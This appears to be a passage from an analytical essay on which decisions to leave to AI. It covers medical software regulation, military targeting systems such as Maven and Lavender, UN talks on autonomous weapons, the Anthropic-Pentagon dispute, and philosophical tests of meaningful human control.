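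The program was so cautious that it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, which would have spared radiologists about 8 percent of their reports. It also wrongly cleared 10 abnormal X-rays, only one of which showed a critical finding. About 1 in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal, a high proportion because most of these hospital patients had something wrong with their chests. Among healthy people having a routine X-ray, the program could clear far more images, and a much smaller share of them would be abnormal.

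### What a clinician can review

American law draws its main line at whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, and so escapes FDA regulation, if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from a diagnostic device.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
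- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it.

The eye and X-ray programs fail the first condition, so they need the FDA's permission. A program that suggests three antibiotics to a physician and explains why can meet all four conditions. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach a little, saying it would not enforce device rules against otherwise qualifying software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

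The last condition requires only that clinicians be able to review a program's reasons, so a program that shows them qualifies even if the physician using it has no time to read them. The reasons may also become harder to judge. According to Nonalgorithmic, from 28 December 2026 a federal rule will no longer require certified health-record systems to disclose how their predictive tools were built and how well they perform.

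Doctronic's program doesn't seem to fit the exemption, at least after it starts sending renewals to pharmacies with no professional to advise. Utah can't waive federal law, and its contract with Doctronic makes the company responsible for getting any federal permission it needs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The eye-screening company had to prove its program's accuracy to a federal regulator before selling a test that ends in a referral, while Doctronic could start renewing prescriptions under an agreement with a state.

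The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's approval. The people who oversee such a system must be able to overrule or stop it, understand its limits, and stay aware of automation bias. The Act does not require them to approve each output, so a program like ChestLink can comply if staff monitor it and can switch it off. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states both backed a delay to August 2028. A separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 would make medical-device law the main source of such requirements, and the Act's duties would no longer apply directly to most devices.

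### Bills on prescribing and on refusing to pay

Utah is now considering a permanent law. A draft that its AI office published on 24 November defines *meaningful review*, as Nonalgorithmic explains. A licensed clinician must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, and must have the authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample doesn't count, nor does an arrangement in which the output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it. Review by someone with too many cases, too little time or too little information doesn't count either. By this definition, the Doctronic pilot would lose meaningful review after its first phase:

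| Phase | When a physician looks | Meaningful review under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| One | Before each renewal goes out | Yes, if the physician has enough time and information |
| Two | After each renewal | No |
| Three | After 5 to 10 percent of renewals | No |

The draft would allow the later phases, in which systems act before review, only under a temporary agreement with the state, like the one Doctronic has, and no such agreement could waive malpractice liability. The draft clearly improves on rules that only require a human in the loop, because it describes how a human check can be a formality. The rule about time will be the hardest to enforce, since the draft sets no limit on cases per hour.

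Other proposals would give software more power. A bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorized it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. Utah's pilot has so far treated these two permissions as separate. Senator Bill Cassidy's draft of October 2026 would have Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. ALEC, a group of state legislators, has posted for discussion a draft *Clinical AI Services Act* that would recognize autonomous AI as a type of healthcare provider.

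Legislators have been more restrictive about software that denies coverage. Insurers use AI to decide whether to pay for treatments, and *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reports that several states passed laws in 2026 requiring human oversight of denials. California has had a similar rule since January 2025, which allows only a physician or another qualified clinician to deny coverage for a treatment as medically unnecessary. Software can still approve a claim alone. The law treats denials differently because a wrong denial may leave a patient untreated, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. The rule protects patients only if the clinician has time to review each denial.

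## Weapons and targeting systems in use and the rules on them

Armies, like hospitals, use most of their AI to inform people or recommend actions. A smaller group of weapons can fire without anyone's approval, and some of these are decades old. The rules on autonomous weapons mainly cover this group, although software that only recommends targets can influence far more strikes.

### Software that proposes targets

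The US military's Maven Smart System puts satellite images, drone video and other data on one map and marks objects that may be worth attacking. People decide what to do about them. A US official told Bloomberg in 2024 that such software had helped find targets for more than 85 strikes in the Middle East that February. Bloomberg also reported a rare comparison of accuracy, in which soldiers correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time and the software about 60 percent of the time, with its accuracy falling below 30 percent in snow. Newer software is probably better, but an officer who knew only the 60 percent figure would have trusted the software far too much in snow.

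Software can also increase the number of targets that people have to check. Israel's army uses a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other sites for attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said in 2023 that the system had produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, whereas the army had previously produced 50 a year there. At 50 a year, analysts have about a week for each target. To give 100 a day the same attention, the army would need more than 700 times as many analysts.

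Another Israeli system, Lavender, reportedly marked people. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* in April 2024, relying on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said Lavender scored most of Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, using information such as their phone contacts and chat groups. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. After officers checked a sample of several hundred and judged about 90 percent correct, the army let staff treat the output almost as an order. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was male. For each junior militant, the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

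An error rate of 10 percent across 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. The rate is uncertain because it depends on the analysts' judgement of who was a militant. The officers said the software wrongly marked police and civil-defence workers, militants' relatives, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Checking the target's sex made some sense because the armed wings have no women, but it could catch only errors that involved women. If a quarter of the wrongly marked people were women, the check would miss three-quarters of the errors, however carefully an officer performed it.

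The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The dispute is about whether Lavender predicts who is a militant and how closely officers checked targets. In a 2023 talk, a senior officer in the army's signals-intelligence unit had described using machine learning to find unknown members of Hamas based on known ones. The public evidence on how closely officers checked targets is the testimony of anonymous officers. Their accounts agree in detail, but outsiders have not inspected the system or its records.

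### The war in Iran

Less is established about the war that the US and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, said in March that they were using AI tools to sort through data and that people made the final decisions about what to shoot. He did not say what the tools recommended, but The Washington Post reported that Anthropic's model Claude, used inside Maven, had helped to propose and rank targets. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic writes that the war helped to reveal how widely the US military uses language models.

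The gravest allegation concerns a school in Minab, where a missile reportedly killed 175 people, many of them children. The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the US at fault, and that officers had used outdated intelligence about a site beside a naval base. Democrats in Congress asked the Pentagon whether AI was involved, and one website concluded that it probably was. None of this establishes that AI chose the school, since a person using outdated intelligence could make the same mistake as easily as a program. The military's records should show whether software proposed the site and whether the people who approved it could see how old the information was.

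### Drones that finish an attack

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot in the last few hundred metres of an attack. Both sides therefore use drones that can finish the attack without the link. The pilot locks onto a vehicle in the video, and software in the drone tracks the vehicle's image and steers the drone into the vehicle. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, Kateryna Bondar reported that such software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent, so one or two drones could do what had taken eight or nine.

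A person still chooses the target, so the machine gains little authority, but the pilot may lose the chance to reconsider. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and without a link nobody can call it off if a bus pulls up beside the vehicle. The crew at Grdelica had the same problem with their first bomb. The software may also lose the vehicle behind trees and start tracking a similar one, in effect choosing a target that nobody approved.

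### Air defence on automatic

The crew of a Patriot battery can set it to a semi-automatic mode, in which they must order each launch, or an automatic mode, in which it fires unless they stop it. Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in both modes in 2003. On 23 March, a Patriot's computer classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired. A British inquiry found that the computer's criteria covered missiles of this kind from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. Ten days later, another battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer had ordered the crew only to make the launchers ready, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

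The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles during the invasion of Iraq, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Two of the Patriots' roughly 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. With so many aircraft and so few missiles, even a tiny error rate was likely to produce such mistakes. The board recommended giving crews more oversight and control, because the system's largely automatic design suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not launch.

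Turning off automatic mode might have saved the F/A-18, but not the Tornado, because the people who shot it down approved the launch. Engineers could have written narrower criteria before the war, which might have saved the Tornado.

The Phalanx naval gun has made mistakes too. During the 1991 Gulf War, one on the US frigate *Jarrett* was in an automatic mode when the battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an incoming missile. The gun fired at the cloud, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*, killing nobody. This incident counts against Devitt's claim that only offensive weapons could meet the gun's criteria.

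### Weapons that search alone

Reports of drones that hunt for targets by themselves are harder to confirm. A UN panel wrote in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that any had killed someone that way. Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could find and choose its own targets, but this is a claim about an enemy's weapon. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armies have deployed drones able to strike independently, but only in a few cases.

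Some drones can attack with or without an operator choosing the target, so the damage doesn't show whether an operator chose it. The drone's records might, but its owner has little reason to publish them.

### Agents that assemble the evidence

When software only proposes targets, a person still approves each strike. Davidovic argues that this approval will be worth very little with some newer systems, called *agents*. In an agent, a language model plans a series of steps, uses tools to carry them out, and checks the results until it reaches a goal. Armies could use agents for *data fusion*, combining sensor data, intercepted messages and patrol reports into one picture.

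Anduril's Lattice software already does data fusion, though Davidovic knows of no public evidence that it relies on a language model. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for developing agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where "kill chain" means the targeting process.

In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says in plain language that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks an agent to work out which. The agent notices that three cameras picked up a little blue, which matches the hostage's clothing, and gives a probable answer. Older software could not do this unless someone had programmed the goal in advance. Four features make it possible:

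- *Initiative.* The agent decides which sensors to use and when to ask a person.
- *Interpretation.* It works out what loosely written reports mean, and what its own instructions require.
- *Setting sub-goals.* It breaks the commander's goal into smaller ones and reorders them as the situation changes.
- *Memory.* It uses earlier observations and decisions to judge new ones.

Davidovic argues that the same features undermine human judgement:

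1. People want human judgement in targeting for the sake of safety, responsibility, human dignity and stable institutions.
2. To serve those purposes, someone's judgement must be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened.
3. Why one target was struck and not another usually depends heavily on which evidence was selected and how it was interpreted.
4. If an agent does the selecting and interpreting, its choices become the main explanation.
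5. A person's final approval therefore doesn't provide the human judgement that the rules call for.

An agent's memory can cause this problem. If it has stored the fact that a tree's shade once changed the apparent colour of a certain enemy vehicle, the agent might accept a lower level of confidence the next time. An officer who thought every proposed target had met a 95 percent threshold could then approve one that hadn't.

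Davidovic calls this a loss of "epistemic authority", but acknowledges using the term unusually, to mean the right and obligation to form appropriate beliefs and make judgements. An agent can take over an officer's epistemic authority in this sense even if nobody has good reason to believe the agent. The argument therefore applies even if agents are accurate.

One objection is that people exercise judgement when they design and test an agent. Davidovic replies that the agent later sets new sub-goals and changes its plans, so neither the developers' nor the commander's intentions explain the outcome well enough. Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic thinks the agent handles too much data too quickly for people to do this, so another AI system would have to monitor it. The people in charge would then judge whether the agents were working properly,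 not whether to strike someone.

The remaining objection is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent suspect because a police officer left out an alibi supported by video. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission mainly explains the mistake.

The comparison works well for an officer who sees only an agent's conclusions. But commanders have always relied on evidence that analysts selected, and that doesn't make their decisions meaningless. When an agent selects the evidence instead of a person, it is harder to hold someone responsible, but it is less clear that mistakes become more likely, since human analysts also leave out important facts. An officer's judgement can also still explain the outcome, as when the officer opens the original video, sees drainpipes and refuses the strike. Such checks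 take time, however, so Davidovic's argument is strongest where the agent is used for its speed.

Davidovic considers banning such agents from data fusion and battle management, but thinks a ban is unrealistic because armies and companies are already adopting them. Davidovic instead proposes ending reliance on human approval where it can't work, testing agents more realistically and with the soldiers who will use them, and limiting how far human judgement may be from the outcome. Davidovic also wants some controls that the language model doesn't interpret. For instance, ordinary code could block any target outside a set area, whatever the agent concluded. Such code would be less useful for enforcing a 95 percent threshold, because it would be checking the agent's own estimate.

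### The American directive

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to *Warfare*. It mainly requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and a commander can exercise judgment by choosing where, when and against what to use a weapon. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. If a semi-autonomous drone loses its communications link, it must not choose new targets by itself.

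The word "appropriate" lets officials treat a ship's defences differently from a drone over a town. But it also makes the rule hard to break, because the directive sets no minimum time or information for making a judgement. It covers weapons, not software that only proposes targets, and the UN group's description of an autonomous weapon omits such software as well:

| System | Who chooses the target | Special US review | UN description |
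|---|---|---|---|
| Software that proposes targets | An officer, from the software's suggestions | None | Outside it |
| Drone that finishes an attack | Its operator | Exempt | Outside it, unless the drone can also choose targets |
| Patriot in automatic mode | The computer, unless the crew stops it | Exempt when defending a base against sudden or massed attack | Within it |
| Drone that searches an area | The drone | Required | Within it |

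A system like Lavender falls outside both sets of rules because an officer approves its suggestions, even if the approval takes only 20 seconds. The general laws of war still apply to each strike.

### What the UN draft means by control

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS would prohibit using autonomous weapons if their effects cannot be "anticipated and limited". It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through measures such as these:

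- A person in a responsible chain of command assesses whether the use is legal.
- Users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon can't significantly change its mission without a person's involvement, including by learning during use.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it can disable or destroy itself.
- It stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

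None of these measures requires anyone to approve each target. The rule against learning a new mission during use would also restrict the kind of memory that worries Davidovic, but the rule would apply only to weapons.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* says that in 2025 the group's chair asked states whether judgement and control could be exercised indirectly, before a weapon selects a target. Many states thought so, and in the final session the chair proposed changing the phrase to "control and human judgement". In the United Nations' transcript of that session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel supported the change because the old wording could suggest that people must control a weapon throughout its operation. Singapore opposed a separate proposal that people keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout, because air-defence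 crews may have only seconds. Bangladesh worried that references to indirect control would make human involvement remote or merely procedural.

The Red Cross took a middle position. Its delegate said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but doesn't necessarily require them to control the weapon directly. This standard is more useful than either phrase because investigators can ask whether the people who launched a weapon knew what it might hit, where and for how long.

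States argued over how well users must understand a weapon. An earlier draft required a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible. In January, Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that this requirement had been removed. It was back by August, when the ICRC (2026) welcomed it, but the final report omitted it again. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the US for weakening the text. The final report also left out ethical considerations and the design and development of weapons.

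A paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons was also removed. In the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the chair explains that some states rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties they already had.

Losing the word "reliable" matters because that word would have tied permission to use a weapon directly to evidence that the weapon works. The ban on effects that users can't anticipate may partly make up for the loss, since nobody can anticipate the effects of a weapon that identifies targets unreliably.

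In a working paper for the session, the ICRC (2026) also proposed two rules that the draft lacks. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and the other would limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, but a house that soldiers are using is a target only while they use it, and a family may have returned by the time a weapon arrives. The rules would allow air defence against missiles and exclude many of the targets that are hardest to identify, but they would also prohibit some lawful and accurate strikes, including many on fighters.

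### The decision of November 2026

The UN group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding treaty. The proposal failed, and on 21 November states instead gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument, leaving open whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

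The US prefers voluntary guidelines and argues that the existing laws of war provide a framework. Russia, India and Turkey support this position (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Russia said at a preparatory meeting in September that it sees no convincing argument for new restrictions and thinks autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). It accepts that people must control them, but wants each state to decide how. Turkey said in a statement the same month that the agreed wording should not be read as requiring constant direct human control (United Nations transcript).

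Military interests also help explain the opposition. According to ABC News, advocacy groups say Russia and the US want more freedom to develop such weapons. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone work.

States that want a treaty argue that existing law was not written with machines that choose targets in mind. Austria told the September meeting that without common rules, countries would adopt many different interpretations, and that more discussion without a clear aim would not settle the remaining disputes. Panama argued that human control is also needed to determine who is legally responsible when the use of a weapon breaks the law.

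The US and Russia are right that the laws of war apply to these weapons, and no state at the talks seems to deny it. But those laws don't specify how long a weapon may search, how large an area it may cover or how many times it may strike. A treaty could set such limits, or at least require commanders to set them. Russia claims, as Arkin does, that the weapons could reduce harm, but the evidence needed to support that claim is missing.

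Several counts suggest that most governments want binding rules, though they measure different things. In September, 76 states, including 70 of the convention's 128 members, supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. By November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the group also counts 130 countries that support such an instrument.

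Some of the reluctant states were not opposed in principle. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN talks fail to agree rules for ‘killer robots’* that the US first proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, while France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. Supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

They could also negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did that in the 1990s after talks under the same convention produced weaker rules. Most countries joined their 1997 treaty, though the US, Russia and China did not. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than one on mines, which inspectors can count in a warehouse, because a software update could turn a drone that needs an operator's approval into one that doesn't.

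### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The company that makes a model can also try to limit its use. Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon was using, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule them out in the future. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

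Anthropic challenged the designation, which rested on two laws. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

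Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons concerned its model's competence, while the Pentagon's reply concerned who had the power to decide. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its army fights, but that claim doesn't make a language model better at recognizing a civilian. A supplier may know more than its customer about where a model fails, so the customer has good reason to listen. But one supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard, because the military can buy another company's model.

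## Proposed tests for where to draw the line

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about a few uses of one company's model. Philosophers have looked for a general test that a hospital or an army could use to determine in advance which decisions to keep from machines, whoever built them.

### Three maxims that Moor rejected

Moor considered three simple tests and called them "dubious maxims", because each one is plausible but gives the wrong answer in some cases.

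*Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.* A computer could competently decide which shoe someone puts on first, but that would be a pointless intrusion. But people may also want to make medical decisions that a computer would make far better, and Moor thought that saving many lives would outweigh their wish to decide. He did not separate doctors' wishes from patients', but his argument is convincing when a doctor wants to keep a decision about someone else and less convincing when patients want to decide about their own bodies.

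One proposed rule is that computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently. Moor replied that some work, such as certain factory jobs or long space flights, is so boring or dangerous that it would be better to accept slightly worse decisions from computers than to have people do it. This is easiest to defend when the people spared the work are also the ones harmed by the errors. An army that accepts more wrong strikes to keep its own pilots safe shifts the danger to other people.

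*Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.* Moor found this the most reasonable of the three. But if computers drove cars much more safely than people do, and accidents soared whenever a person took over, there would be a strong case for preventing people from overriding them. John Ladd, another philosopher, disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought people must always be able to take back control where an error could be disastrous, because they handle surprises better than computers do.

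Both could be right about different failures. If drivers prevent 10 crashes by taking over and cause 50, locking them out of the controls prevents a net 40 crashes. But if a faulty update sends every car through red lights, the lock could lead to far more crashes than it had ever prevented.

### Keeping basic values for people

Moor himself thought people should use computers to make decisions wherever this serves human goals better than the alternatives. His one absolute limit was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or which of them take priority. His examples of basic values include promoting life and happiness, reducing suffering and seeking truth. People judge all other decisions by these values, so if a computer changed the values, for instance by putting the welfare of computers above that of people, its decisions could be flawless by the new standard.

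Moor thought this limit would still leave computers a wide range of decisions, because basic values rarely change. People would have to keep asking what a computer is competent to do, what evidence shows that competence, and why it, rather than a person, should make a particular decision. He worried that economic pressure would discourage these questions. In one of his examples, a company announces that a computer has decided on a 20 percent layoff, when the computer has only identified the 20 percent of employees with the least seniority. The announcement hides the fact that managers chose both the number and the criterion.

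In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, a reply to Moor's paper, Johnson (2025) argues that nobody can keep computers from choosing values, because values are intertwined with how computers make decisions. For example, IBM's cancer program ranked treatments by disease-free survival, which put time without cancer ahead of comfort for every patient.

Moor could reply that people chose that criterion and the program only applied it. That defence is fair when someone can name the criterion, but it is weaker for a language model that learned its priorities from thousands of pieces of feedback, since possibly no one chose them. The limit is also much stricter than Moor supposed, because it covers priorities among values. Many choices about cancer treatment involve a trade-off between a longer life and less suffering, both of which are on Moor's list. Patients disagree about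 which matters more, and a patient may change their mind after a bad month of chemotherapy.

Johnson's objection therefore shows that the limit can't separate decisions that involve values from those that don't. A weaker limit could still require that someone be able to state which values a program applies, and that the patient, or an official who answers for the program, be able to change them.

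### Oversight without approving each decision

Kuflik argued in *Computers in control* (1999) that people can reasonably leave individual decisions to a person or computer with greater expertise, but can't reasonably give up "background-oversight" responsibility. They must be prepared, at least from time to time, to review whether the expert is doing what they authorized, and to withdraw the authority if not.

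The main reason is that people are fallible, and so are the machines they design. Kuflik added that people magnify their fallibility if they rely on computers so heavily that they lose touch with the experience that went into the programs. A hospital that reviews its software once a year therefore also needs reviewers who still know how to do the work.

This test is much less demanding than a ban on decisions people cannot override, since periodic review can satisfy it. Review works badly when there are few decisions to examine. If a ship's gun fires twice a year, reviewers will have ten firings to study after five years. Even if all ten were correct, the reviewers could be 95 percent confident only that the gun's error rate was below about 26 percent. Review may also come too late, since a computer that launched nuclear missiles by mistake could cause the deaths of everyone able to withdraw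 its authority. Even when a weapon fires often, reviewers can't judge its decisions if the army never learns whom it hit.

Kuflik also thought that people should do some things themselves even if a computer is more reliable, such as choosing a present for a friend or solving the daily crossword. Deciding how to spend one's last months may be another, but renewing a prescription for blood-pressure tablets is not.

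### Significantly better than people

A stricter test comes from *human factors*, the study of how people work with machines. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more advanced a system is, the more may depend on the person who steps in when it fails, and that person has had little to do but watch. Even highly motivated people can watch closely for rare faults for only about half an hour. They stay more alert when the machine obviously makes mistakes.

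One rule drawn from this research is that, with a few exceptions, people should use a decision tool in high-stakes work only if it is significantly better than they are at the task, or at the part of the task it handles. Complacency would then do little harm, since someone who followed the tool blindly would still do better than someone who decided alone. One exception is a tool that has obvious flaws but also has information people lack, which can be useful as long as people still make the decisions.

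The rule is more practical than it sounds because it can be applied to parts of a task. New Zealand's public accident insurer receives about 2 million claims a year and accepts about 96 percent of them. In 2018 it planned to let a program approve simple claims, such as one for stitching a cut, and pass the others to staff. The program could not decline a claim, so its mistakes might cost the insurer money but would not deprive an injured person of treatment.

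A machine can outperform people and still be too unreliable to use without supervision, which is a problem for the rule. In the Boston emergency-department experiment, the model did better than both physicians at triage, but its list was wrong for about a third of the patients. A physician who can examine the patient might catch some of those errors, so the model's better performance doesn't justify removing the physician.

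The rule is also too strict for patients who would otherwise see nobody. And it gives no guidance when people disagree about what "better" means, as they may about another round of chemotherapy for a frail patient.

### Describing and evaluating

*Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (Robbins, 2020) proposes sorting decisions by the kind of answer a machine gives. An image program might label a picture "man", "black bag" and "inside", which are descriptions that anyone can check by looking. It might also label the man "suspicious" or "dangerous", which philosophers call *thick* evaluative terms because they both describe and judge. Robbins would restrict machines to descriptions, ruling out thick terms as well as *thin* ones like "bad" that judge without describing. A camera system could report that a man is alone and loitering, and a guard would then decide whether that was suspicious.

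Calling a person suspicious means deciding which facts count against that person. If residents of a white neighbourhood report a man to the police as suspicious only because he is Black, others can hold them accountable for misusing the word. An opaque program could label people suspicious because of their race without anyone noticing.

Robbins gives four further reasons against letting machines make evaluations in *What machines shouldn't do* (2025). Nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates. Machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires. They should not be in a position to change people's values. And people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which current AI can't provide.

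The point about measurement is important but overstated. Specialists did rate MYCIN's prescriptions, which are partly evaluations, although the ratings measured only approval. Language models can now give considerations when asked, but those considerations may not be what led to the answer.

A harder problem for Robbins is that a machine can kill people using only descriptions. "Rocket launcher" and "man carrying a long tube" are both descriptions. If officers order a weapon to fire at everything that matches such a description, the weapon never evaluates anything. Robbins could answer that the officers made the evaluation when they wrote the order, but they evaluated a category without knowing that it would include a plumber.

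A program can also determine what a person concludes by choosing which descriptions to report. Suppose it reports that a man is alone, standing around and wearing a heavy coat, but leaves out that he is at a bus stop in January. The guard will probably find him suspicious, although the program used no evaluative words. Restricting machines to descriptions therefore protects people's judgement only if they can also see what the machine left out.

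### Tracking and tracing

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the British campaign group Article 36 used it for the principle that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. It caught on because, as *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out, putting a person in the loop does not guarantee that the person is effective. But diplomats and engineers had no detailed account of what would be enough to make control meaningful.

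Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, starting from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see that a person in the street needs help and still be unable to go outside, so the process that keeps them indoors does not respond to a reason they recognize. By contrast, someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin chose that method and is responsible for the result.

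Applied to machines, the theory gives two necessary conditions:

- *Tracking.* The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- *Tracing.* At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person also understands, or could understand, that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

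A system can give correct answers by relying on irrelevant features. One program learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so the program would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Tracing can assign responsibility to an earlier decision, as when people blame a drunk driver for choosing to drink. It fails if the people with the relevant knowledge are not the ones who accept responsibility. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though everyone meant well.

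Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. Commanders could in principle control a weapon by choosing carefully where to use it, but they would have to know, among other things, how well its attacks would comply with the law there, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off in time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that commanders could reliably assess all this. They judged that the weapons of 2018 would fail the test if they started attacks without supervision in an unpredictable environment.

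They also describe a case that shows the conditions aren't sufficient. A commander uses a weapon to gain an advantage, knowing that it can't comply with the laws of war. The weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander understands it and is clearly to blame. The attack is a crime even though it meets both conditions and is therefore under meaningful human control.

They acknowledge as a weakness that people must first agree on which reasons are relevant. An officer and a human rights lawyer could both accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a particular weapon meets it. Tracing also allows the person who understands the system to be far removed from its use, and that person may be a designer who left the project years ago. Davidovic's proposal to limit how far human judgement may be from the outcome would help with this.

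*Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* offers a version of the test that is easier to check. It divides control into understanding, time and the capacity to intervene. Opacity reduces understanding, a large number of rapid decisions uses up the time, and irreversible action removes the capacity to intervene. An inspector can count the seconds officers spend on each target. But a ship's gun in automatic mode, which could pass the tracking and tracing test, would fail this one for lack of time, even if the captain understood the gun well and chose carefully when to switch it on.

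### From weapons to patients

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought people should keep meaningful control wherever life and physical integrity are at stake, including in health care. The 2023 review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* reports obstacles familiar to weapons designers, such as opaque algorithms and the inefficiency of human supervision. It quotes researchers who consider such control essential but "difficult to translate into requirements and evaluate in completed systems".

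Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that in medicine the relevant people include patients, so a system must respond to patients' reasons too. They test this on NarxCare, the opioid risk score. Physicians formally decide whether to prescribe opioids, but those who prescribe them to a patient with a high score can become legally liable and risk losing their right to practise. The score may also rise with the distance a patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy, though patients may travel far because they live in the countryside as well as because they are seeking drugs. In one study, 20 percent of the patients flagged as shopping around for doctors and pharmacies had cancer.

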